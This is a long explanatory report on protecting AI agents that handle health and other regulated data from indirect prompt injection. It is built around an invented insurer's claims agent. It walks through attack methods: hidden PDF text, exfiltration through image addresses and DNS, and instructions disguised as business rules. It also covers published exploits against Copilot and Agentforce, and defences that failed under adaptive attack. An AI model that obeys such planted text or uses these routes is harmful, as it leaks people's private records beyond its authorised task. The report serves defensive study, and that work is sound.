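# Infrastructure controls and model-level defences for AI agents that handle regulated data

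## AI agents, regulated data and where a safeguard can sit

An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can search a mailbox, open the messages it finds, write a summary and save it to a file without anyone approving each step. Organisations now connect agents to health, financial and personal records, and let the same agents read letters, emails and web pages written by outsiders. This text can redirect an agent, and an agent that can read records and send emails can leak those records. Engineers disagree about where the main protection against this should sit.

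### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice to industry from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding is mostly ordinary code.

A tool call is a model's request to run an outside function, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. The model writes the request in an agreed format, giving the function's name and the values to pass to it. The scaffolding, which is separate software, reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces either another request or a final answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues,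 2025) describes this arrangement as a model calling tools in a loop. Because the model never accesses the database directly, a check can block its request before the scaffolding acts on it.

A model's context is the text it is given. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, explain that the scaffolding assembles this context as a single structured prompt. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, then data from elsewhere: retrieved documents, results of earlier tool calls, and notes the agent saved during previous tasks. Untrusted content is any text or image in the context that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have created. Saved notes can be untrusted too. If an agent copies a sentence from a hostile document into its memory, that sentence can appear in the context of an unrelated task weeks later.

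### A claims agent

An invented example will serve throughout. A health insurer with 2 million members runs a claims agent. It reads incoming letters and their attachments, looks up the member's record, drafts a decision and emails the claimant. One claim goes like this:

1. A letter arrives with a physiotherapy invoice attached as a PDF. The scaffolding puts the insurer's standing instructions, the letter and the text of the invoice into the model's context.
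2. The model requests a record lookup, using the membership number in the letter. The database returns the member's diagnoses, past claims, address and payment details.
3. The model compares the invoice with the member's cover and drafts a decision.
4. The model requests an email to the claimant with the decision in it, and the mail system sends it.

By step 4 the context is a single sequence containing text from the insurer, text from the insurer's database and text from the letter, which anyone could have written.

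Suppose also that the insurer made two choices that a busy but reasonable team might well make. The agent's database account can read any of the 2 million records, because nobody knows which member will write next. The email tool can send to any address, because members change theirs.

The records in that database are regulated data, meaning that the law or a binding industry rule governs how they are handled. Health data includes diagnoses, treatments and the claims that reveal them. In the United States, it falls under the health-privacy law HIPAA when an insurer or a hospital holds it. Payment-card data, such as card numbers and security codes, falls under PCI DSS, a standard that the card companies impose by contract. Personal data is the broadest category. In European law it covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including a name, an address or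 a membership number that the insurer can trace to someone. A single member record can contain all three, and each brings its own duties, such as showing a regulator or an auditor what protection was in place.

Some official advice would rule out the insurer's claims agent altogether. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data. Safeguards still matter because many organisations want to use agents for sensitive work anyway.

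### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to make it act against its user or operator. It is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in content that the agent reads while working, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model can comply because current models enforce no boundary between data and instructions.

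More is at stake with the claims agent than an interview slot. Somebody could add a line of white text, invisible to a human reader, at the foot of the physiotherapy invoice, with an instruction to email fifty other members' records to an outside address. If the model obeys, it requests fifty lookups that its account permits and one email that its mail tool permits, without any password leaking or software breaking.

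Agents can also do damage with no attacker present. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to email Mike about a project and picks the wrong Mike. At the insurer, an agent could send a diagnosis to a stranger if two members had the same name. A safeguard that only looks for hostile text will miss this mistake, but checking the recipient's address against the member's record might catch it.

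### Two families of safeguard

A model-level defence changes or steers how the model behaves. The main example is adversarial training, in which developers show the model many examples of injected instructions and reward it for ignoring or flagging them. Developers can also label a letter as "data" in the prompt, or tell the model in its standing instructions to disregard any requests the letter contains. These are model-level defences too, because they work only if the model responds as intended.

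An infrastructure control is a safeguard that systems around the model enforce, whatever the model produces. Four kinds will come up repeatedly.

Least privilege means giving an identity only the access its present task needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar bot that violates this principle because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to change with each request, rather than stay a small fixed set, so that an agent helping with creative writing cannot delete files during that task even if it may at other times. For the claims agent, this would mean access to only one of the 2 million members' records while it handles that member's claim.

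A policy engine is software outside the model that intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows or denies it according to written rules. Díaz and colleagues sketch a rule for a shopping agent that blocks purchases above 500 dollars and asks the user to confirm those between 100 and 500. Rules can also depend on the agent's earlier actions, such as one that blocks external email if the agent has just read something from a suspicious source.

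Logging records the agent's inputs, the tools it called, the values it passed to them, and the outputs. A log helps detect an attack and reconstruct it afterwards, but it cannot stop one by itself. It also holds a second copy of any regulated data that passed through the agent, so it needs its own protection.

Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools classify sensitive data and alert on, mask or block its movement. A DLP tool on the insurer's mail server might block a message that contains fifty membership numbers. Such tools predate agents, but vendors have begun to connect them to AI products. Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft connects its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to its Purview DLP policies and to the sensitivity labels that organisations put on their documents.

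### Location and kind

Whether a safeguard sits inside or outside the model is a separate question from whether it applies a fixed rule or a learned judgement, but much of the writing on this subject treats them as one.

As a result, the published groupings disagree. Christodorescu and colleagues list a detector that uses a second language model to screen inputs under "model-level defenses", alongside training, although the detector is a separate program. Díaz and colleagues put adversarial training and separate "guard models" in one layer, which they call reasoning-based. That label correctly describes how both work, but it hides the fact that an organisation can add a guard model to an agent it bought and usually cannot retrain the agent's own model. NIST counts prompt engineering, the wording of instructions to the model, as a system-level control, although it works only by steering the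 model. Google's *Controls*, a catalogue of security measures for AI, uses "infrastructure controls" to mean the protection of stored models and datasets, and lists input and output filtering under "model controls".

None of these groupings is wrong for its purpose. But an insurer told that a product sits outside the model may assume that it follows fixed rules, which is not always true. Classifying safeguards by both whether they sit outside the model and whether they follow fixed rules gives four categories, three of which have familiar examples.

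| | Fixed rule | Learned judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the model** | No established example | Training the model to ignore instructions it finds in a claimant's letter |
| **Outside the model** | A permission: the agent's account can read member records but cannot delete them | A classifier that scores each tool call and blocks those that look like an attack |

The classifier in the bottom right is a learned filter, meaning a separate classifier or probe that makes probabilistic judgements about incoming content or outgoing actions. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. A learned filter can sit at the same chokepoint as a policy engine, intercept the same requests and return the same allow-or-deny answer, so the difference shows only when somebody tries to fool it. DLP belongs in both columns, since some DLP tools match fixed patterns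 such as the format of a card number and others rely on trained classifiers.

The cell for fixed rules inside a model is empty because a written instruction does not guarantee what a model will do. The insurer's standing instructions might include the sentence "Never email anyone except the claimant." The model's output also depends on everything else in its context, so it usually conforms to that sentence, but not always. The sentence therefore belongs in the learned column. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about training a model never to do something: the resulting guarantee is statistical and depends on the inputs. They list a possible fixed rule inside a model as long-term research. It would involve finding the part of a trained model that handles some security-relevant step and altering it so that it discards its output whenever a policy forbids that step.

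The column matters because an attacker can try again. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a gatekeeper that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and point out that attackers can exploit the other 1%. Someone who sends the insurer a hundred differently worded letters would succeed about once on average, and more often if they learn from the failures. A permission that forbids deletion will block every one of those attempts, provided the insurer has configured it correctly.

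A different weakness of fixed rules is that they don't account for situations their writers did not anticipate. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document is sometimes what the user wanted and sometimes theft, and that it is hard to write a simple rule that distinguishes the two. The claims agent reads a record and then sends an email for every claim, so a rule against that sequence would stop it from working.

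### The question in dispute

Hardly anyone proposes using only one kind of safeguard. Microsoft (2025) says it defends against indirect prompt injection with a mixture of probabilistic and deterministic measures, and Google's published approach is also a hybrid. People disagree about which safeguard has to hold when the others fail, and therefore about where an organisation with regulated data should focus its effort and what it may let the agent do. The answer depends on how often current models still follow injected text, whether systems around the model can detect misuse of the agent's legitimate access, and what the law requires an organisation to demonstrate.

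One view is that protection should come from infrastructure, through access control, logging and data loss prevention (DLP). Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* quotes Shubham Saboo and Eric Dong of Google, who describe letting the model reason while "the underlying infrastructure enforces strict limits".

A second view is that the insurer should rely on the model's own resistance, choosing a model that recognises the white text on the invoice as a planted instruction and carries on with the claim, and judging vendors by how reliably their models do so.

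The third view is that developers should redesign the agent so that untrusted text never reaches a component with the authority to do harm. David C relays a simple version of this idea from an online exchange between Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. While a claims agent built this way had a stranger's letter in its context, it could do only what the insurer would let that stranger do.

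## Why manipulation through untrusted text is hard to prevent

A line of white text on an invoice can redirect the claims agent because the language model receives text from the insurer and text from the document as one sequence, even though the scaffolding can distinguish between them.

### One sequence of tokens

When the physiotherapy invoice arrives, the software goes through these steps:

1. The scaffolding assembles the context, putting a marker at the start of each part to show whose text follows.
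2. A tokeniser, which is ordinary code, cuts the result into tokens (short runs of characters, about four on average) and replaces each token with a number. The markers become tokens as well.
3. The model takes the whole sequence and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again.
4. If the new tokens spell out a tool call, its result joins the sequence and step 3 starts again.

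Current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data because of step 3. As David C puts it, inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training can make a model favour the operator's part of the sequence, but only as a learned tendency. The invoice's tokens go into the same calculation as the insurer's, so a sentence in the invoice that resembles an operator's instruction can have the same effect as one.

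The insurer can't prevent manipulation by stopping the invoice from influencing the model, because the treatment, the date and the price all have to affect the decision.

A planted instruction also tends to stay in the sequence. In an essay quoted by Willison (2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out that a summary of the conversation will include the injection, while clearing the memory removes context the agent needs.

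### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language most programs use to query databases. Suppose the insurer's website has a box for a membership number, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change what the query does, and might get back every member's record. This attack is called SQL injection. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that lost data to such attacks in the 2010s.

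The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a query with a placeholder where the membership number belongs, and the database works out the query's structure from that template alone. The visitor's text then fills the placeholder as a value, so even if it is valid SQL, the database only compares it with the stored membership numbers. This holds for every input, so the programmer doesn't need to foresee particular attacks. According to David C, better defaults of this sort have made SQL injection rare on websites, though only after a decade of breaches.

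A parameterised query works because the database determines which operation to run before it processes the user's input. A language model has no such stage, because its output depends on the entire token sequence, and a label marking untrusted text as data is only more tokens in that sequence. Willison wrote in 2022 that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not how to beat prompt injection reliably. He was also troubled that no amount of automated testing could make him certain that every untried wording would fail.

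### The confused deputy

David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection does harm, because it leads security staff to wait for a fix like the parameterised query. He prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks, for the attacker's benefit.

An office print server might be able to open every file on the network, since staff may need to print any of them. A clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll file could then get a copy by asking the server to print it, without breaking into anything or stealing a password. Engineers can fix this because the request identifies the clerk, so the server can check the clerk's own permissions before it opens the file.

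When the claims agent's model requests another member's record, that request results from all the tokens in its context. The scaffolding can't tell from the request whether the insurer's instructions or the invoice led to it. This is a good reason to accept David C's description of models as "inherently confusable" deputies. He concludes that organisations should treat prompt injection as a lasting risk and reduce it mainly by limiting what the system around the model can do. He says a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

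He writes in one place that the risk can't be mitigated, and elsewhere that there is "a good chance" it will never be mitigated the way SQL injection was. His argument is about how current models work, so it supports the more cautious claim.

### Why lists of forbidden phrases fail

David C warns against scanning incoming letters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and rejecting any that match, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The attacker can also translate it, misspell it, encode it or lay it out as a table or a system log. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, built an automated attack that tried all of these disguises without anyone suggesting them.

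Many of the successful attacks contained no suspicious phrases. They read like routine office procedure, with an extra step the agent must complete before it can finish the user's task. Real letters to insurers are full of similar instructions. A filter strict enough to catch the malicious instructions will also reject some legitimate ones, and the text alone may not be enough to tell them apart. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev gives the example of a request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use, which could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief.

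### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers have published much better defences than a list of phrases, and their papers often report that almost no attacks get through. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that these results came from weak tests. Most of the papers had used a fixed set of known attacks or an automated attack not adjusted to the defence. The group therefore tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the defended system behaves.

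Some of the twelve work through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Others, such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Four are learned filters that screen text for injections. The last two rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON infers that the outside text caused it. (Two of the twelve defend only against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The other ten are relevant here.)

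In the main automated attack on agents, a language model proposed variations on a planted text, the researchers ran them against the defended agent, and a second model scored how close each came to succeeding. The first model then revised the best attempts, for up to 800 tries per scenario. For some defences, the researchers instead trained an attacking model by trial and error. They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 people wrote planted texts by hand and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

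The table shows the search results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. The scenarios come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. The attack columns show the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the injected action. For the adaptive search, a scenario counts if at least one of the 800 tries succeeded.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
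|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Hidden test | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON had appeared to block the fixed attack completely. PIGuard resisted the search best, but an agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent. Defences based on training did no better. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. The attacks on StruQ worked mostly by imitating the operator's instructions, as one would expect if the model has only a learned tendency to distinguish the operator from outsiders.

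The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, without any information about how the defence worked. When the researchers gave the attacking model information about the second run, it found planted texts that triggered no malicious actions during that run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

In the 29 scenarios that both the human competitors and the search attempted, at least one competitor succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. Most individual submissions failed. MELON reduced the share of submissions that worked against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, but people still got through because they could keep trying.

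These numbers don't predict how often a real letter would redirect the insurer's agent. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and detailed feedback, in some cases including a filter's confidence score, because they wanted to test whether a defence could hold at all. Somebody who posts letters to an insurer sees only the replies. The success rate also depended on the model. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence, though the researchers expected a larger budget to raise these rates.

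Nasr and colleagues' results are also from 2025, and newer models resist manipulation far better. On one benchmark in July 2026, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded within fifteen attempts in 2.0% of cases. Nasr and colleagues excluded designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would have failed in most of the scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

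### Whether prevention is impossible

The Opus 5 figure comes from *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). Schneier nevertheless writes that we know prevention is "impossible in the general case". A reader commented on the post that the paper behind this claim is about jailbreaks rather than injected text, and that other architectures might not have the weakness.

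Schneier doesn't name the paper in that sentence, but the most likely candidate is Vassilev's, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. NIST announced it as a mathematical proof that nobody can make AI completely unassailable "using conventional security models". Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) also reported the result, but noted that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt.

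The proof in the December 2025 version adapts a result by the logician Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal rules. It uses a hypothetical checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. For a fixed number *n*, each forbidden prompt *x* has a corresponding statement, "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

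Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some *x*. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, and output the *x* it applies to. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For a large enough *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits but still outputs *x*, which contradicts the verified statement. So for large *n* the checker can never verify such a statement, even though many of them are true.

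This is a sound style of argument, but it doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompt will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't verify is about how far a prompt can be compressed, which a filter doesn't need to know to block the prompt. The theorem would apply even to a filter that rejected every letter, though no letter would get past that filter.

Vassilev also counts access controls and policy engines among the guardrails the theorem covers. But a permission that forbids deletion doesn't judge text, so no wording can bypass it.

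If Schneier meant a different paper, it was probably one he discussed in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023). That paper showed how to generate jailbreaks automatically, and Schneier remarked that nobody knew how to patch such weaknesses in general. This is evidence that the problem is hard, but it is far from a proof that no solution exists.

Two other 2026 papers address the question more directly, and Vaughan (2026), in *The Prompt Injection Impossibility*, presents both as formal proofs that nobody can fully solve prompt injection. According to Vaughan, the one by Bhatt and colleagues proves that a defence wrapped around a model can't have all three of these properties: small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output, legitimate outputs come through unharmed, and every unsafe output is blocked. This limits what filters can do, but it leaves open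 a defence that gives up one of the properties, such as a hard rule that cuts off an action entirely at some threshold.

According to Vaughan, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, argues that legitimate work is full of instructions from outside, so whether to follow one depends on the context, which an attacker can fake. For example, a claimant might write to an insurer, "Please send the decision to my daughter, as I am in hospital." The insurer may well want its agent to do that, but a thief can write the same sentence. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe the message, as a human clerk would.

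Nobody has yet prevented prompt injection, and good test results don't prove otherwise. Willison (2026) made this point in June about a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He agreed that training had made attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

The claim that developers can't prevent this manipulation in current designs rests on the fact that models process instructions and untrusted text as a single sequence of tokens. Nobody has proved the claim, but the argument for it is strong, and the reader who disputed Schneier's post found it plausible too. The claim applies to the model and doesn't rule out a system that limits what a deceived model can do.

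None of these papers proves that the problem is unsolvable for every future architecture. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) once predicted that some researcher would eventually work out how to separate the data path from the control path. An insurer that buys a claims agent today still has to assume that some letter will redirect the agent.

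## How an agent with legitimate access is steered into harm

Someone who redirects the insurer's claims agent with a letter steals data through the database account and email tool the agent already has, so security staff who look for stolen passwords or exploited software bugs would find neither.

### One letter, followed through the insurer's systems

A limit on the number of records per email might stop an attack that uses an invoice to request fifty members' records, but a more careful attacker could request just one. Suppose a man wants the medical history of his former wife, whose membership number he still has from an old policy. He files a small claim of his own and attaches a PDF invoice. In the PDF he hides text claiming that billing rules require the decision letter to include a second member's treatment history, and he gives her number.

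If the model follows the hidden text, the claim goes like this:

| Step | System | What the system receives | What would give the attack away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The letter arrives | Mail gateway and virus scanner | A PDF with no harmful code in it | The PDF contains text that a human reader can't see |
| 2. The scaffolding builds the context | Scaffolding | The insurer's instructions, the letter and all the text of the invoice | A sentence in the invoice tells the insurer what to put in its letter |
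| 3. The model requests the man's record | Database | A permitted query from the agent's account | Nothing, since the claim requires this lookup |
| 4. The model requests the woman's record | Database | Another permitted query from the same account | The claim has nothing to do with her |
| 5. The model requests an email | Mail server and DLP tool | A decision letter to a claimant, with diagnoses in it | Some of the diagnoses belong to someone else |
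| 6. An auditor checks the day's work | Log | Two successful lookups and one successful email | The second lookup doesn't match the claim |

The email in step 5 even complies with the instruction "Never email anyone except the claimant", because the man is the claimant. The mail server can't catch the mistake because it has no copy of the members' records, so it can't check whose diagnoses the letter contains. The database can't catch it either, because it has no copy of the claim, and a second lookup isn't suspicious in itself, since a parent may claim for a child on the same policy. The scaffolding handles all the relevant information, but it will compare the records with the claim only if somebody has programmed it to.

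Criminals have already tried the kind of file in step 1. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes a PDF made with a tool sold on criminal forums. It looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an email address. VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners, did not flag the PDF, because the instruction was the only malicious thing in it. Proofpoint thinks an agent might not process the part of the file that holds the instruction. The sellers also offer a method that hides the instruction as white text on a white background.

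### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a short test for whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. The danger arises when one agent combines three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

The claims agent has all three, in its database account, its incoming letters and its email tool.

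External communication is the easiest of these to overlook because it doesn't require an email tool. A model's answer can include the web address of an image, and the software that displays the answer will then request the image from the server at that address. If the model has written a member's diagnosis into the address, whoever runs the server can read it in the request, even if the image doesn't exist. A link works the same way once someone clicks it.

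The three capabilities can also come from different suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models, encourages users to mix tools, so somebody who adds a web tool to an agent that already reads their email may give it all three without noticing. A single tool can sometimes provide all three. Willison's example is the MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which could read comments that anyone can post, read private code, and publish changes that others could see.

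The test identifies agents that an attacker could exploit, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would work. Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent, but some newer models resist far better. The test also covers only data theft. An invoice that leads the claims agent to approve a false claim does harm without sending any data out. The Agents Rule of Two, which SC Media describes as a generalisation of the trifecta, also covers an agent's ability to change things outside itself.

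Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had shown were vulnerable to this kind of theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. After such a fix, the agent still reads untrusted text and still has access to the data, so an attacker can use another route if one exists.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

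Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have permission to open. Aim Security, a company specialising in AI security, found a flaw in it that SecurityWeek reported under the name EchoLeak. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Its wording addresses a human reader, so Microsoft's learned filter for injected instructions doesn't block it.
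2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves material that seems relevant, including the attacker's email.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes confidential information into the address of an image.
4. Software requests the image, which delivers the information to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't need to open the email or click on anything. The attack used the employee's own permission to read company data. It also had to get around the software that removes outside links from Copilot's answers, so Reddy and Gujral describe a chain of bypasses in *EchoLeak*.

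Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*), and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft said it had no evidence of exploitation and that no customers were harmed, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) also lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment was made three days after the record was published.

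In December 2026 the same research team, which had moved to Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim, published three more ways of getting data out of Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the team used AI agents to write and test the hostile emails for this attack, which it called ReLeak. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that the email presented as a routine business requirement. Many of the successful attacks by Nasr and colleagues had presented their instructions the same way.

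After EchoLeak, Microsoft had restricted the sites from which a user's browser could load images. ReLeak avoided this restriction by getting other Microsoft systems to make the request:

- Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched an image whose address contained the stolen information.
- Copilot created a document with such an address in it, and a background service that processes new files opened the address.
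- Copilot ran program code in an environment that Microsoft had meant to isolate from the internet, and the code got around the restrictions and sent the data out directly.

Each method could expose the emails, documents and financial information that the employee could open. At the insurer, that could include health records in a claims handler's mailbox. Microsoft patched the three flaws between September and November 2026, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

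Researchers at the security company Varonis had found another route in June 2026. According to The Next Web, a single click on a crafted link made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft closed that route and the others that were reported, but an email from a stranger could still redirect Copilot eighteen months after the EchoLeak fix.

### Public forms and customer records

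Agents that process forms from the public are more like the claims agent. Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce product lets companies run agents on those records. They can also add a "Web-to-Lead" form to their websites, which turns whatever a visitor types into a new record.

Zenity Labs, a security research group, used this method in an attack called SalesBleed, which it published in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the attacker submits a form containing hidden instructions and waits for an agent to process the new record during normal work. The agent then follows the instructions and uses its Query Records tool to fetch data about other customers. The attacker needs no account or password because the company has already given the agent this tool for legitimate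 queries.

Salesforce's Trusted URLs safeguard was supposed to redact links that could carry data out. Zenity got past it using DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. To look up a name, a computer sends it to a server responsible for that name. An attacker who runs that server can read any data in the name, even if no web page loads.

Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes. The researchers point out that the instructions could have been written to extract any data the tool could access, which in a typical installation includes contacts, and therefore personal data. Salesforce received the report in June and finished repairing the redaction on 18 August. Infosecurity Magazine mentions no theft from a real customer.

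Two flaws that Capsule Security published in April 2026 match the insurer's situation even more closely, because they could make an agent send data out by email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes both. In PipeLeak, text in a public Salesforce form could make an agent email out the details of other people who had filled it in. In ShareLeak, text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, could make an agent send customer data to an attacker's address. OECD's entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) describes flaws that researchers discovered and the vendors patched, although its headline suggests that someone stole data.

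Salesforce responded by requiring, by default, that a person confirm emails from agents, according to Claw Times, a minor news site that cites VentureBeat. This change doesn't depend on recognising a forbidden link. But an employee at the insurer approving the letter to the former husband would see an ordinary decision letter and need to notice that part of the medical history wasn't his.

Claw Times also reports Capsule's finding that Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak didn't fully stop data from leaving. This claim needs independent confirmation. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) shows that Capsule released its research on the two flaws as it launched a product for blocking unsafe actions by agents. The flaws themselves are better established, since both vendors issued fixes.

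### How often attackers try this

All the attacks on Copilot and Agentforce described above were demonstrations by researchers. To find out what real attackers were doing, Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl, an archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software first picked out pages containing typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

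Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, advertising by businesses that wanted AI assistants to recommend them, and attempts to keep agents away. A few were meant to steal data, and others to delete the files on a user's computer. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

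That percentage is a poor measure of the risk to an insurer. Google doesn't give the number of malicious pages, so the rise could represent few attacks. The attempts at theft were crude, and one was clearly a website owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, the study would have missed the most relevant attacks. Common Crawl doesn't include private letters or emails, and a search for typical phrases is unlikely to find an instruction worded like a business requirement.

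The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one page with complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Forcepoint's researcher thought this level of detail indicated a working attack rather than a test. The company also found the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Both studies looked for planted instructions, so they don't show how many agents obeyed them.

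In July 2026 Proofpoint reported that criminals were selling subscriptions, from about 150 dollars a month, to tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant may read one that its user never accepted. Proofpoint regards these techniques as experimental and suspects that most criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

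Discussion of AI agents has also grown on criminal forums. The security company Bitsight followed 16 forums from February to August 2026 and found that combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. All discussion of AI rose by 45%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). The 67% rise doesn't reflect only interest in hijacking other people's agents, because criminals also discuss using agents in their own attacks. One seller advertised an agent that scans targets for weaknesses using stolen AI accounts, at the account owners' expense.

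Underhill (2026) notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that, at the time of its July research, Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using these attacks widely. According to an SC Media article sponsored by the security company Sophos, the threat is "still mostly theory" and no well-known disaster has yet hit a large enterprise. This admission is fairly convincing because Sophos has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

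The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring. Microsoft could look for signs that anyone had used EchoLeak once it had the details. But an insurer that doesn't know what to look for would find two successful lookups and an ordinary email in its log, and might never discover the theft. The evidence supports treating this as a proven method that criminals have begun to explore, though it isn't enough to estimate how many such letters the insurer should expect.

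### A leak with no attacker

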